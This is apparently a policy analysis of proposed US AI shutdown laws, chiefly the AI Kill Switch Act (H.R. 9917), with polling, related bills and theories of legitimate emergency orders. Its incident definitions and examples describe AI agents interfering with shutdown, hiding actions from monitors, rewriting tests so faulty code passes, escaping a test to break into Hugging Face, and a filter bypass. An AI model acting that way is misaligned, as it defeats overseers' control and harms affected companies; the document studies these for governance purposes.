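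Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing program in the U.S. Department of Energy. Every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. Testers would attack the systems as skillfully as real attackers would. The department would also estimate how likely each system is to escape control or cause other harm, and recommend ways to contain it. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

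The bill stops short of a shutdown power. Developers would have to take part in testing to deploy a model, but they wouldn't have to pass, so a developer could cooperate fully, do badly in the tests and release the model anyway. However, because the bill counts providing access to a system as deployment, a developer that stopped cooperating would arguably have to withdraw a model already in use. Any larger powers would come later. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to learn what companies are building before deciding how much control to take, whereas Lieu and Moran want an emergency power right away.

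Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, wants off switches because he thinks they would benefit the industry. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says in the press release from Lieu's office. He argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers that their competitors can't.

If that were the only consideration, developers would build good off switches without a law. A law could still help, because customers can't easily check whether a developer's off switch works, and one company's accident can turn people against the whole industry. But these are mainly reasons for a common standard and regular tests, and much weaker reasons for letting a government department shut systems down.

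### What Trump has said

Within five months, President Trump agreed that AI should have a kill switch, dismissed the danger as a hoax and offered himself as the safeguard. In April, a Fox Business interviewer asked him whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI’s President and CEO on Trump’s support for an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). On September 10, Scribner reported Trump's remark about stopping AI systems: we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." Scribner noted that no such button exists.

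Three days later Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On September 14 he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, quoted in Salina Post's *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI* (2026).

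These statements conflict on whether AI is dangerous, but less on who should stop it. Trump did not ask Congress for a new power in any of them, and by September he was citing the action against Anthropic as proof that he already had one. If he is right, a statute would mostly add conditions to a power that presidents already use. Supporters of legislation can reply that they want those conditions because a developer can't plan around one person's judgment, and the next president may judge differently.

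Vice President JD Vance found it strange that so many of the companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and compared it to a Trojan horse. Hawley and Vance both distrust large technology companies, but this leads Hawley to want more regulation and Vance to be wary of it.

House leaders split along party lines over who should act. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted Trump to convene everyone at the White House and take the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive action now" and planned to discuss the kill switch proposal with his party. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post. Lieu wants Congress to pass the kill switch bill in the lame-duck session, before the new members take their seats in January, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband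 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Before the election, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, Giella reports.

### What voters think

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The press release does not give the question's wording or the sample size. The requirement it describes applies to developers, and a voter could support that without wanting Homeland Security to decide when developers use the capability.

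Politico published a more detailed survey in September. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 US adults online between September 13 and 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Seventeen percent called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20 percent called it "significant" and 26 percent called it moderate. Forty-eight percent said AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits.

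Harris and Trump voters differed less on the danger than on what to do about it. Of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 70 percent saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. Harris voters favored a pause by 58 percent to 28. Trump voters favored one by 44 percent to 40, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That is close to an even split, given the larger margin of error for subgroups.

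Public First ran the poll within days of an Anthropic researcher resigning over the danger of AI and Amodei publishing an essay that called for a slowdown, so respondents may have been unusually anxious. Neither question was about a power to shut down a model. A person can want development to continue and still want somebody to be able to stop a model that goes wrong.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October Associated Press-NORC poll that bears more directly on government power. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

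Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten favored a careful approach to developing it, but no regulator won a majority: 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president. The summer's incidents may have changed some minds since then.

### Disagreement about who decides, and when

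Politicians are divided in much the same way. The individual bills are often clearer about who would decide than Klaassen and Frazier acknowledge, but they differ on who that would be.

Like Lieu, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants a kill switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would require one in any advanced model sold in the United States, but he would let companies decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that such an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay.

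Other proposals would apply at different moments. Senators negotiating a broader bill wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Representatives Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, want national standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them and revoking their access. Lieu and Moran would let officials act after a serious incident. But their trigger excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it doesn't fit the incident that prompted the bill, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

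Politicians also disagree about whether federal law should override state AI laws. The Senate negotiators' draft would do so, while Lieu has said he would reject a federal law that stops states from going further. By late September, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Members of both parties want someone to be able to stop a dangerous AI system, but a politician who supports a "kill switch" may well oppose giving the government control of it. The objection is therefore right about the politics, but it doesn't refute the case for a government power, which depends on how fast harms spread and on what developers stand to lose.

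Kennedy's bill and Lieu's both require developers to build a way to shut their systems down, so Congress could pass that requirement first and decide later who may order a shutdown. That would be easier, but officials could still pressure a company in private or use an export control, as they did in June. A better off switch would make it easier for the company to comply. If Congress leaves open who may order a shutdown, the president and the departments will probably decide for themselves.

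## How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

Lieu and Moran's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect civilian computer networks. The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9917. Lieu's office published a fifteen-page draft, most of which is one new section for the Homeland Security Act of 2002.

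### Which companies and models the bill covers

The bill applies to a "covered entity" with a "covered technology", meaning an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power, valued at the prevailing US price for cloud computing. A developer with its own cheap chips therefore can't avoid the bill by reporting a lower cost.

A company is a covered entity if it operates such a system or a product that contains one, offers the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, took in at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. It need not have trained the model. A cloud company that earned enough by selling access to another developer's model would also have to be able to stop it, which makes sense because either company could keep the model running.

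The bill attaches the revenue and access conditions to the company, and only the $100 million condition to the system. On this reading, a company that qualifies through an older model has to be able to shut down every system it has above the $100 million threshold, including new ones. Broadband Breakfast seems to read the bill differently, as requiring a company to meet the revenue condition separately for each model. Because the condition uses the previous year's revenue, that would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release, and by then a more powerful one may have replaced it. Claude Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. The first reading fits the wording better, and exempting the newest models would be odd in a law about the most powerful ones. A company could still contest it, and the sponsors could prevent the dispute by adding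 a sentence.

The Secretary would have to update both definitions, including their figures, by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. In doing so, they would have to consider factors including the burden on small businesses, a system's capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and how its weights are released. Some updating is unavoidable because computing power gets cheaper, so a training run that costs $100 million today will cost less in a few years. But updating by rule would also let a later administration make the law much broader or narrower without going back to Congress. The rules could not cover anyone who offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, because the bill itself exempts them.

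### What a company must be able to do

CISA's rules, also due within 90 days, would require a company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. Suspending a pattern of use might mean blocking every request that probes hospital networks for weaknesses, whoever sends it. Either the company or the Secretary could identify the accounts that pose a risk, and the risk could be as minor as a breach of the company's terms of service.

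The Secretary would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, though the rules would not have to include it. The measures range from slowing a system down or disabling one of its capabilities to shutting it down fully. They include moving whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, which is the closest the bill comes to the "safe state" in the EU's AI Act. For example, a hospital that uses a model for scheduling could switch to last year's version instead of losing the service.

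CISA would have up to 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so the binding rules could arrive three months before the guidance on how to comply. The bill doesn't require companies to test their off switches, and until the Secretary issues an order, companies decide for themselves whether to use them.

### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident. The bill defines four kinds, and excludes anything that happens in structured testing:

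- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down, or sabotage of one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by a system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

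The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions while working with critical infrastructure, changing its safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring mechanism, or getting unauthorized access to its own weights. But the definition is very broad and isn't limited to these examples. Coding agents, for instance, sometimes rewrite a test so that their faulty program passes. An agent that does this is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, so on a literal reading it has caused a covered incident.

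A company would have to report each covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Because the definition is so broad, CISA could receive thousands of trivial reports, or companies could decide for themselves which incidents matter and report very few. Fifteen days is also slow for an emergency power, since a developer in OpenAI's position in July could legally wait until a week after it had stopped its agents to tell the government.

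### "Has occurred"

Many summaries of the bill suggest that it would allow action against models that might do harm. The press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes orders against a system "that can cause catastrophic harm", and Politico wrote of models "that the government deems too dangerous". *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) described models that put human life or the economy at risk.

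The bill is narrower than that, because the Secretary must determine that a covered incident "has occurred". If testers found that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the Secretary could not order it offline for that reason, however good the evidence. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in the graduated measures that the Secretary has to consider when writing the rules. So neither of the tests that Hoefer described after the June cut-off would be enough for an order, because both concern what a model can do.

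In another way, the bill is broader than some summaries suggest. Only one of its four kinds of incident requires any harm. A system that hid a single action from a monitor would qualify even if nobody was hurt. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes orders that apply when a deployed model "causes catastrophic harm".

Requiring an event helps because officials can check whether a system disabled its monitor more easily than they can predict what it will do next year, and because it is harder to make up an event than to claim a fear. However, some dangers give no warning. If a model's first serious incident is an epidemic, an order afterwards comes too late. The bill handles gradual loss of control much better than it handles people misusing an obedient model.

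### What the Secretary may order

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. No judge takes part at this stage, and the bill sets no standard of evidence for deciding that an incident has occurred.

The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It may include any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. Slowing a system down is not one of them, but the word "include" could allow an order to require it. Because the definitions are so broad, proportionality is an important limit. It should stop the Secretary from shutting down a whole model because one agent rewrote a test.

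The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. CISA would have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or similar review. Preserving the weights would let investigators study what went wrong and the company restore the service if the order was a mistake. It would also mean a dangerous system still existed and could be stolen or restarted.

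The Secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the decision, the actions ordered and the company involved. The bill sets no deadline for this report and does not require a public version. It exempts from freedom-of-information laws any nonpublic information that companies submit. Users could therefore learn that a model is no longer available long before they see any evidence for the decision.

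The bill's most serious omission is that it doesn't limit how long an order lasts or specify what a company must do to have it lifted. Officials could therefore disagree about what would end an order, as they did in June.

### The appeal timetable

A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and can challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The table shows when the bill's deadlines would fall if an order had been issued at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, when Anthropic received its letter.

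| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Company petitions the Secretary | 48 hours after the order | Sunday, June 14 |
| Secretary decides | Five days after the petition | Friday, June 19 |
| Company petitions the court | 60 days after the order | Tuesday, August 11 |

A petition to the Secretary does not pause the order, so the model stays off while the petition is pending. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails. This rule keeps the company from waiting indefinitely, but it also lets the Secretary reject a petition without giving a reason or even reading it.

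A company that used its full 48 hours and got no answer would count as refused after a week, with 53 days left to go to court. But the bill doesn't require reconsideration before a company goes to court, so it could apparently go on the first day. Federal courts can generally suspend an agency's order while they review it, and the bill neither confirms nor removes that power. The judges would have no deadline for a final ruling, so the company's best hope of a quick return would be to persuade them to suspend the order.

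Forty-eight hours is very little time to answer a technical accusation, especially over a weekend. In June, Anthropic had to test Amazon's findings on several other models before it could show that the findings were ordinary. The bill lets only the company that receives the order use these appeals. A customer like Legion, which sued over its loss of Fable, would need another legal basis to challenge an order.

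### Is the penalty large enough?

After notice and a chance for a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). If the Secretary ordered all of Anthropic's models offline and the company refused, the maximum fine of $20 million a day would take about 11 percent of that revenue. This comparison overstates the incentive to defy an order, because running models is expensive and an order might cover only one of them. The maximum fine would take all the revenue from a model that earned less than $20 million a day.

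The smallest company the bill covers takes in $500 million a year from AI, or about $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine would be more than fourteen times that daily revenue. A flat penalty is therefore ruinous for the smallest covered companies and weakest against the largest developers, which have the most powerful models. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would work better.

Besides the fine, the Secretary can refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to order compliance. A company that disobeys the court risks being held in contempt. Open defiance seems unlikely, given that Anthropic took both models offline in under five hours even though it disagreed with the June letter.

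A more realistic problem is that a company's off switch fails, and the bill has a loophole for this case. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it, the violation doesn't count. The sponsors probably had small faults in mind, but the clause makes no exception for emergency orders. A company that tried to shut a model down and couldn't might owe no fines for a month, when they could otherwise reach $600 million.

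### The Hugging Face incident

Lieu and Moran justified the bill by citing the break-in at Hugging Face, but it isn't clear whether the bill would cover it. The agents that broke in came from an internal OpenAI test that prompted models "to pursue advanced exploitation", as the company put it in a statement quoted by Broadband Breakfast. The bill excludes incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing", but its definition of red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, requires a "controlled environment".

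The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents escaped, because the environment was no longer controlled. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other" structured testing without defining it. Red-teaming requires a controlled environment, so "other" testing could include tests without one. The government could respond that Hugging Face's production servers were not part of anyone's test, so an attack on them took place outside the testing. The government's reading is closer to what the sponsors evidently want, but OpenAI's matches the text at least as well.

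The same uncertainty applies to the Anthropic and Meta intrusions, which also happened during tests. In an August interview republished by his office, Lieu cited AI models' "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as the reason to pass the bill that year. Much of the evidence for the bill therefore comes from events it may not cover.

The Act needs some exclusion for testing. Testers deliberately provoke models into hiding things and resisting shutdown, and companies would test less if provoking this behavior could lead to a government order. The sponsors could keep this protection and close the gap by excluding only behavior that stays inside the test environment.

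### A jailbreak that has done no harm

Suppose a researcher gets past a model's filters and the model writes a working attack program that nobody uses. Nobody has died or interfered with a shutdown instruction, and the model has hidden nothing. The argument for calling this a loss of control is weak, because the model did what its user asked, while the bill's examples all describe a system that disobeys or evades control. An official might still make that argument, since the developer did not intend the model to write such programs.

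So the Secretary probably could not have ordered Fable 5 offline in June. Amazon's researchers were also testing the model when they found the bypass, which would give Anthropic another defense. But the bill does not repeal or limit any export-control power, so the Commerce Department could still have sent the same letter. Lieu's office criticizes the use of export law against Anthropic, yet the bill would only add a second shutdown power. If Congress wants officials to use only the new procedure, it will have to require that.

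### An unreleased model

Broadband Breakfast says the bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. That would exclude OpenAI's research prototype, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack. On the broader reading, the bill applies to OpenAI because of the models it sells, and OpenAI must be able to shut down the prototype too. If the prototype gained access to its own weights during ordinary work inside the company, the Secretary could order OpenAI to stop it.

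Even under the broader reading, the bill would not apply to a well-funded laboratory with no products, however powerful its models were, because it would have no customers or revenue. This matters because a developer may use its strongest models internally for months before selling them. CISA could try to close this gap when it updates the definitions.

### A free open-weight model

Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. His office quotes him as saying that once these models are released, "people just take them and they can change whatever it is they want". A developer earns no direct revenue from weights it gives away, and publishing a file for download is not clearly a "hosted service" or anything similar.

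But the bill contains no general exemption for open weights. A cloud company that earned $500 million a year by running a large open-weight model for customers would qualify like any other provider. It would have to be able to stop its own copy, though an order to do so would leave everyone else's copies running. The Secretary must consider how weights are released when updating the definitions, so CISA could try to cover more open-weight developers later. Lieu did not rule out including open-weight models in the "alert system", which would be more realistic than requiring a developer to shut down copies it doesn't control.

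### The AI Emergency Button Act

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, apparently Senate bill S. 5417, lets companies decide whether to shut down a system, so it avoids the questions of evidence, consultation and appeal that come with a government order. But it does nothing about a developer that has a working off switch and chooses not to use it. Kennedy's worst case is an AI model that improves itself until people can no longer control it, according to The Express Tribune. A company that had lost control of its model would have strong reason to use the off switch, but the switch might no longer work.

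Paul's objection about medical software largely does not apply to H.R. 9917, because few medical products earn $500 million from a large AI model. The bill might well cover a search engine with a frontier model built in.

On September 24, Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title as Kennedy's. In his announcement, Kean said the bill would require developers to install an "emergency kill switch". Feldgoise and colleagues group S. 5417, Kean's bill and H.R. 9917 as proposals to require such switches, and note that only some proposals would let officials order their use.

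### Where the bills stand

None of the three had become law by late November. H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Paul's objection in September kept the Senate bill from passing quickly but did not defeat it. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called this the latest of several failed attempts to advance AI legislation. The day before, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or the other pending AI bills to advance. Kean's bill was still a proposal when Feldgoise and colleagues wrote about it on November 12.

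Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast. That bill could give officials a way to learn about a dangerous model before it causes an incident, which they would not have under the kill switch bill alone.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, overlaps with part of H.R. 9917. Its sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on AI developers. H.R. 9917 leaves state AI laws alone, apart from the rules on public records. On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would keep stricter state laws, but had not yet released the text.

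Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

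## The case for dividing the authority, and what would make an order legitimate

H.R. 9917 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown without anyone else's agreement, and the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a similar power. Some people who want governments to be able to stop a dangerous model think this is too much power for one official. They would rather have different people identify the danger, order the shutdown and review the order.

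Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants checks on both. Klaassen and Frazier leave open in their title whether anyone should have "a license to kill AI". Their questions about who decides, what the switch shuts off and when that is justified have to be answered together. For example, an official who can only suspend one account needs less supervision than one who can shut off a model for everyone.

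Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) also raises the question of how the public will know that a decision was justified. Existing law offers little help. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

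### Amodei's proposal

Amodei published the essay on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter. He wants the law to require a qualified third party to test models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The tests would cover four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results indicated an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. Officials could use this power only for those four dangers, and the law would have to protect developers from political favoritism.

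Unlike H.R. 9917, this would let the government act before an incident.

In a framework released with the essay, Anthropic (2026) sets out several ways to limit the agency that holds this power. The most restrictive version would let the agency act only on a finding of one of four violations, not on its own view of the risk. The violations are missing reports, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, an evaluator who lacked time or access, and an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would then have to ask a court for a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, a provisional remedy could come first, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

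Under those rules, officials could not have acted in June on Amazon's finding alone. They would have needed an independent evaluator to confirm that the bypass made Fable 5 dangerous, and Anthropic's later comparison with other models suggests that the evaluator would have said no. But the same rules could keep officials from acting when they know something the evaluator doesn't. If the National Security Agency learned that foreign spies were using a model to plan an attack, it would have to wait for an evaluator who might not be allowed to see the intelligence.

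Anthropic would have to obey these rules, so it has an interest in rules it can meet. It doesn't seem to be using them to keep out small competitors, since the framework exempts developers with less than $500 million in annual AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, is weaker. Its outside evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

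Amodei uses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and can ground them, as his model. Its record is mixed. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the FAA grounded the plane only after China and the European Union had. Congressional investigators later criticized the agency for delegating much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. A regulator can have clear legal power to stop a product and still depend too heavily on the manufacturer to know when to use it.

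### What makes an order legitimate

An order is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it as rightfully made, even when it goes against them. Legitimacy is different from legality. A court might have upheld Lutnick's letter, but Anthropic could still have had good grounds to complain about how Commerce reached the decision.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence over decisions, usually through the lawmakers they elect. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the public. Vivien Schmidt, another political scientist, later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is fair and open and whether officials have to answer for what they do.

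The June order had little democratic input. Congress passed the export-control law in 2018, before the public had used anything like Fable 5, and nobody voted on whether Commerce should be able to withdraw a chatbot. A statute about AI shutdowns would be better, but only if it set real limits, because a law that let a secretary stop any model they considered dangerous would leave nearly the whole decision to them.

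Fair procedure matters most to the losing side. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported on interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with police and courts. Their view of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the process was fair than on whether they won. These findings may not apply to companies, and Anthropic obeyed the June letter despite its objections. But officials also need developers to report problems early, and a developer that expects arbitrary treatment has less reason to do so.

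An order also has to do more good than harm. A careful procedure that takes six months is no use against a model that is helping attackers now. But a good result doesn't justify skipping the procedure, because an official who guesses correctly once may guess wrongly the next time.

### Lessons from emergency powers

Governments have long needed ways to act quickly in a crisis without keeping the extra power afterwards. In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator for up to six months, and normally appointed someone other than himself.

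Modern American law is looser. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency and renew it every year. To end one against the president's wishes, Congress has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. Presidents have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979.

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed the opposite default in "The Emergency Constitution" (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or two. After that, the emergency would end unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue it for about two months. The next extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70 percent, and any further extension 80 percent. Ackerman reasoned that if the danger is real, the government should be able to persuade its opponents. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which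 a simple majority can extend a state of emergency once and later extensions need 60 percent.

Ackerman was writing about terrorist attacks, after which the danger usually fades. A model that can help design a pathogen stays as dangerous unless somebody changes it or its safeguards. Once renewing a shutdown requires 80 percent of the vote, 21 of the 100 US senators could bring the model back. Ackerman would answer that the legislature has had months to pass an ordinary law by then. That works for a whole class of models but less well for one company's product, because legislators have little technical knowledge and the company and its competitors would lobby them.

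The principle is still useful if other people do the voting. One official could stop a model for a few days, a judge could extend the order for some weeks, and anything longer could require an independent body to agree.

Ackerman also wanted the government to compensate innocent people it had detained. Under a similar rule for AI, the government would compensate developers, and perhaps customers such as Legion, for a shutdown that turned out to have no basis. This rule would make officials more careful, though possibly too careful when the evidence is incomplete. The FRONTIER Act does not provide for such compensation.

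### A checklist

These theories suggest six tests for a shutdown order:

- **A standard set in advance.** Developers should be able to tell beforehand what would justify an order.
- **Evidence that others can review.** Officials should put their reasons in writing and show the evidence to the company and to whoever hears its appeal.
- **A decision-maker without a stake.** Whoever decides should not gain from the result.
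- **A time limit.** The order should end on a fixed date unless someone justifies it again.
- **Prompt review.** Someone other than the person who gave the order should examine it within days or weeks.
- **Equal treatment.** Models with the same abilities and safeguards should face the same rules.

The June letter did badly on all six. Commerce had published no standard, and Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon blacklisting. The order had no end date, no court ruled on it before it ended, and comparable models stayed online. Just Security described "a cloud of suspicion" that senior officials were picking favorites.

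Hardly anyone meets the third test completely. A developer loses revenue if its model goes offline, the government buys developers' models, and an evaluator may depend on fees from the developer it evaluates. Involving people with different interests is more realistic, because they are unlikely to make the same self-serving mistake.

### Independent verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

An independent verifier is an outside body that checks a developer's safety claims. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in such bodies in 2019. The government would set the goals and license private regulators, and each developer would have to hire one. Private regulators can pay for scarce technical staff and change their tests faster than an agency can change its rules.

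The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would apply this idea to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

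The main weakness is that the developer chooses its verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with top ratings later failed. Anthropic calls the problem "evaluator shopping" and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators to developers at random. The bill relies on conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a license. A verifier would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But it would be immune from lawsuits over a resulting catastrophe, except for willful misconduct.

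The FRONTIER Act would divide the work of gathering evidence but leave the shutdown decision with one person, the Secretary. The verifier would have no vote. The Secretary could issue an order without a referral, or ignore a referral. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security, whom the Secretary appoints, but would not need the under secretary's agreement.

It does more to limit what the Secretary can do. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary would also have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. A final order would require written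 findings and last 90 days, but the Secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

Every order would also have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once those conditions were met. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement.

The FRONTIER Act is weaker on review. The Secretary could choose the official who runs the hearing. No court could examine a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, unless the developer made a constitutional claim. The June shutdown took Fable 5 offline for nineteen days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge looking at the evidence.

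The standard is more precise than the one in H.R. 9917, but its definition of "imminent" is loose. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill defines such a risk as "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, that includes a risk that exists today even if no disaster is near.

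The bill also excludes information available elsewhere, but only if the source is not an AI model of this general kind. A developer in Anthropic's position probably could not defend itself just by showing that competing chatbots gave the same answers.

The bill would clearly cover unreleased models and, unlike H.R. 9917, laboratories with no revenue. It would also be the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out some uses of export-control law, but perhaps not the one in June. A future secretary could cite the threat of foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick did, and argue that it had nothing to do with imminent catastrophe.

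### Orders from a court

Another design would let officials ask for a shutdown but leave the decision to a judge. American surveillance law shows how this can work when there is no time to wait for a ruling. The Attorney General can approve emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance has to stop.

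That court usually hears only from the government and approves the great majority of applications, so critics call it a rubber stamp. A judge considering a shutdown would have the advantage of also hearing from the developer and its experts, though less so if the government relied on classified evidence that the developer couldn't see.

Judges also know little about AI. They could rely on a verifier's report, as they rely on expert witnesses in other cases, but then a poor report could mislead both the officials and the court.

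### Requiring several approvals

A law could also require several people to agree before anyone stopped a model. Amodei suggests something like this for fully autonomous weapons, where a legal review panel or the courts could have "their finger on an 'off switch'". The effect of requiring agreement depends on the voting rule.

Suppose three officials consider an order independently. Each has a 10 percent chance of approving an order that isn't needed, and a 10 percent chance of rejecting one that is.

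| Rule | Chance of approving a needless order | Chance of missing a needed order |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of three can order it | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring unanimity nearly eliminates needless shutdowns but misses more than a quarter of the necessary ones. Requiring two votes out of three leads to fewer errors of both kinds than leaving the decision to a single official.

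The numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the officials make mistakes independently. If three cabinet secretaries all follow the president's wishes, requiring three signatures adds little protection over requiring one. The president can dismiss all the officials whom H.R. 9917 involves in an order, so requiring them to agree would add less protection than a vote by a judge or a verifier.

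### California's plan

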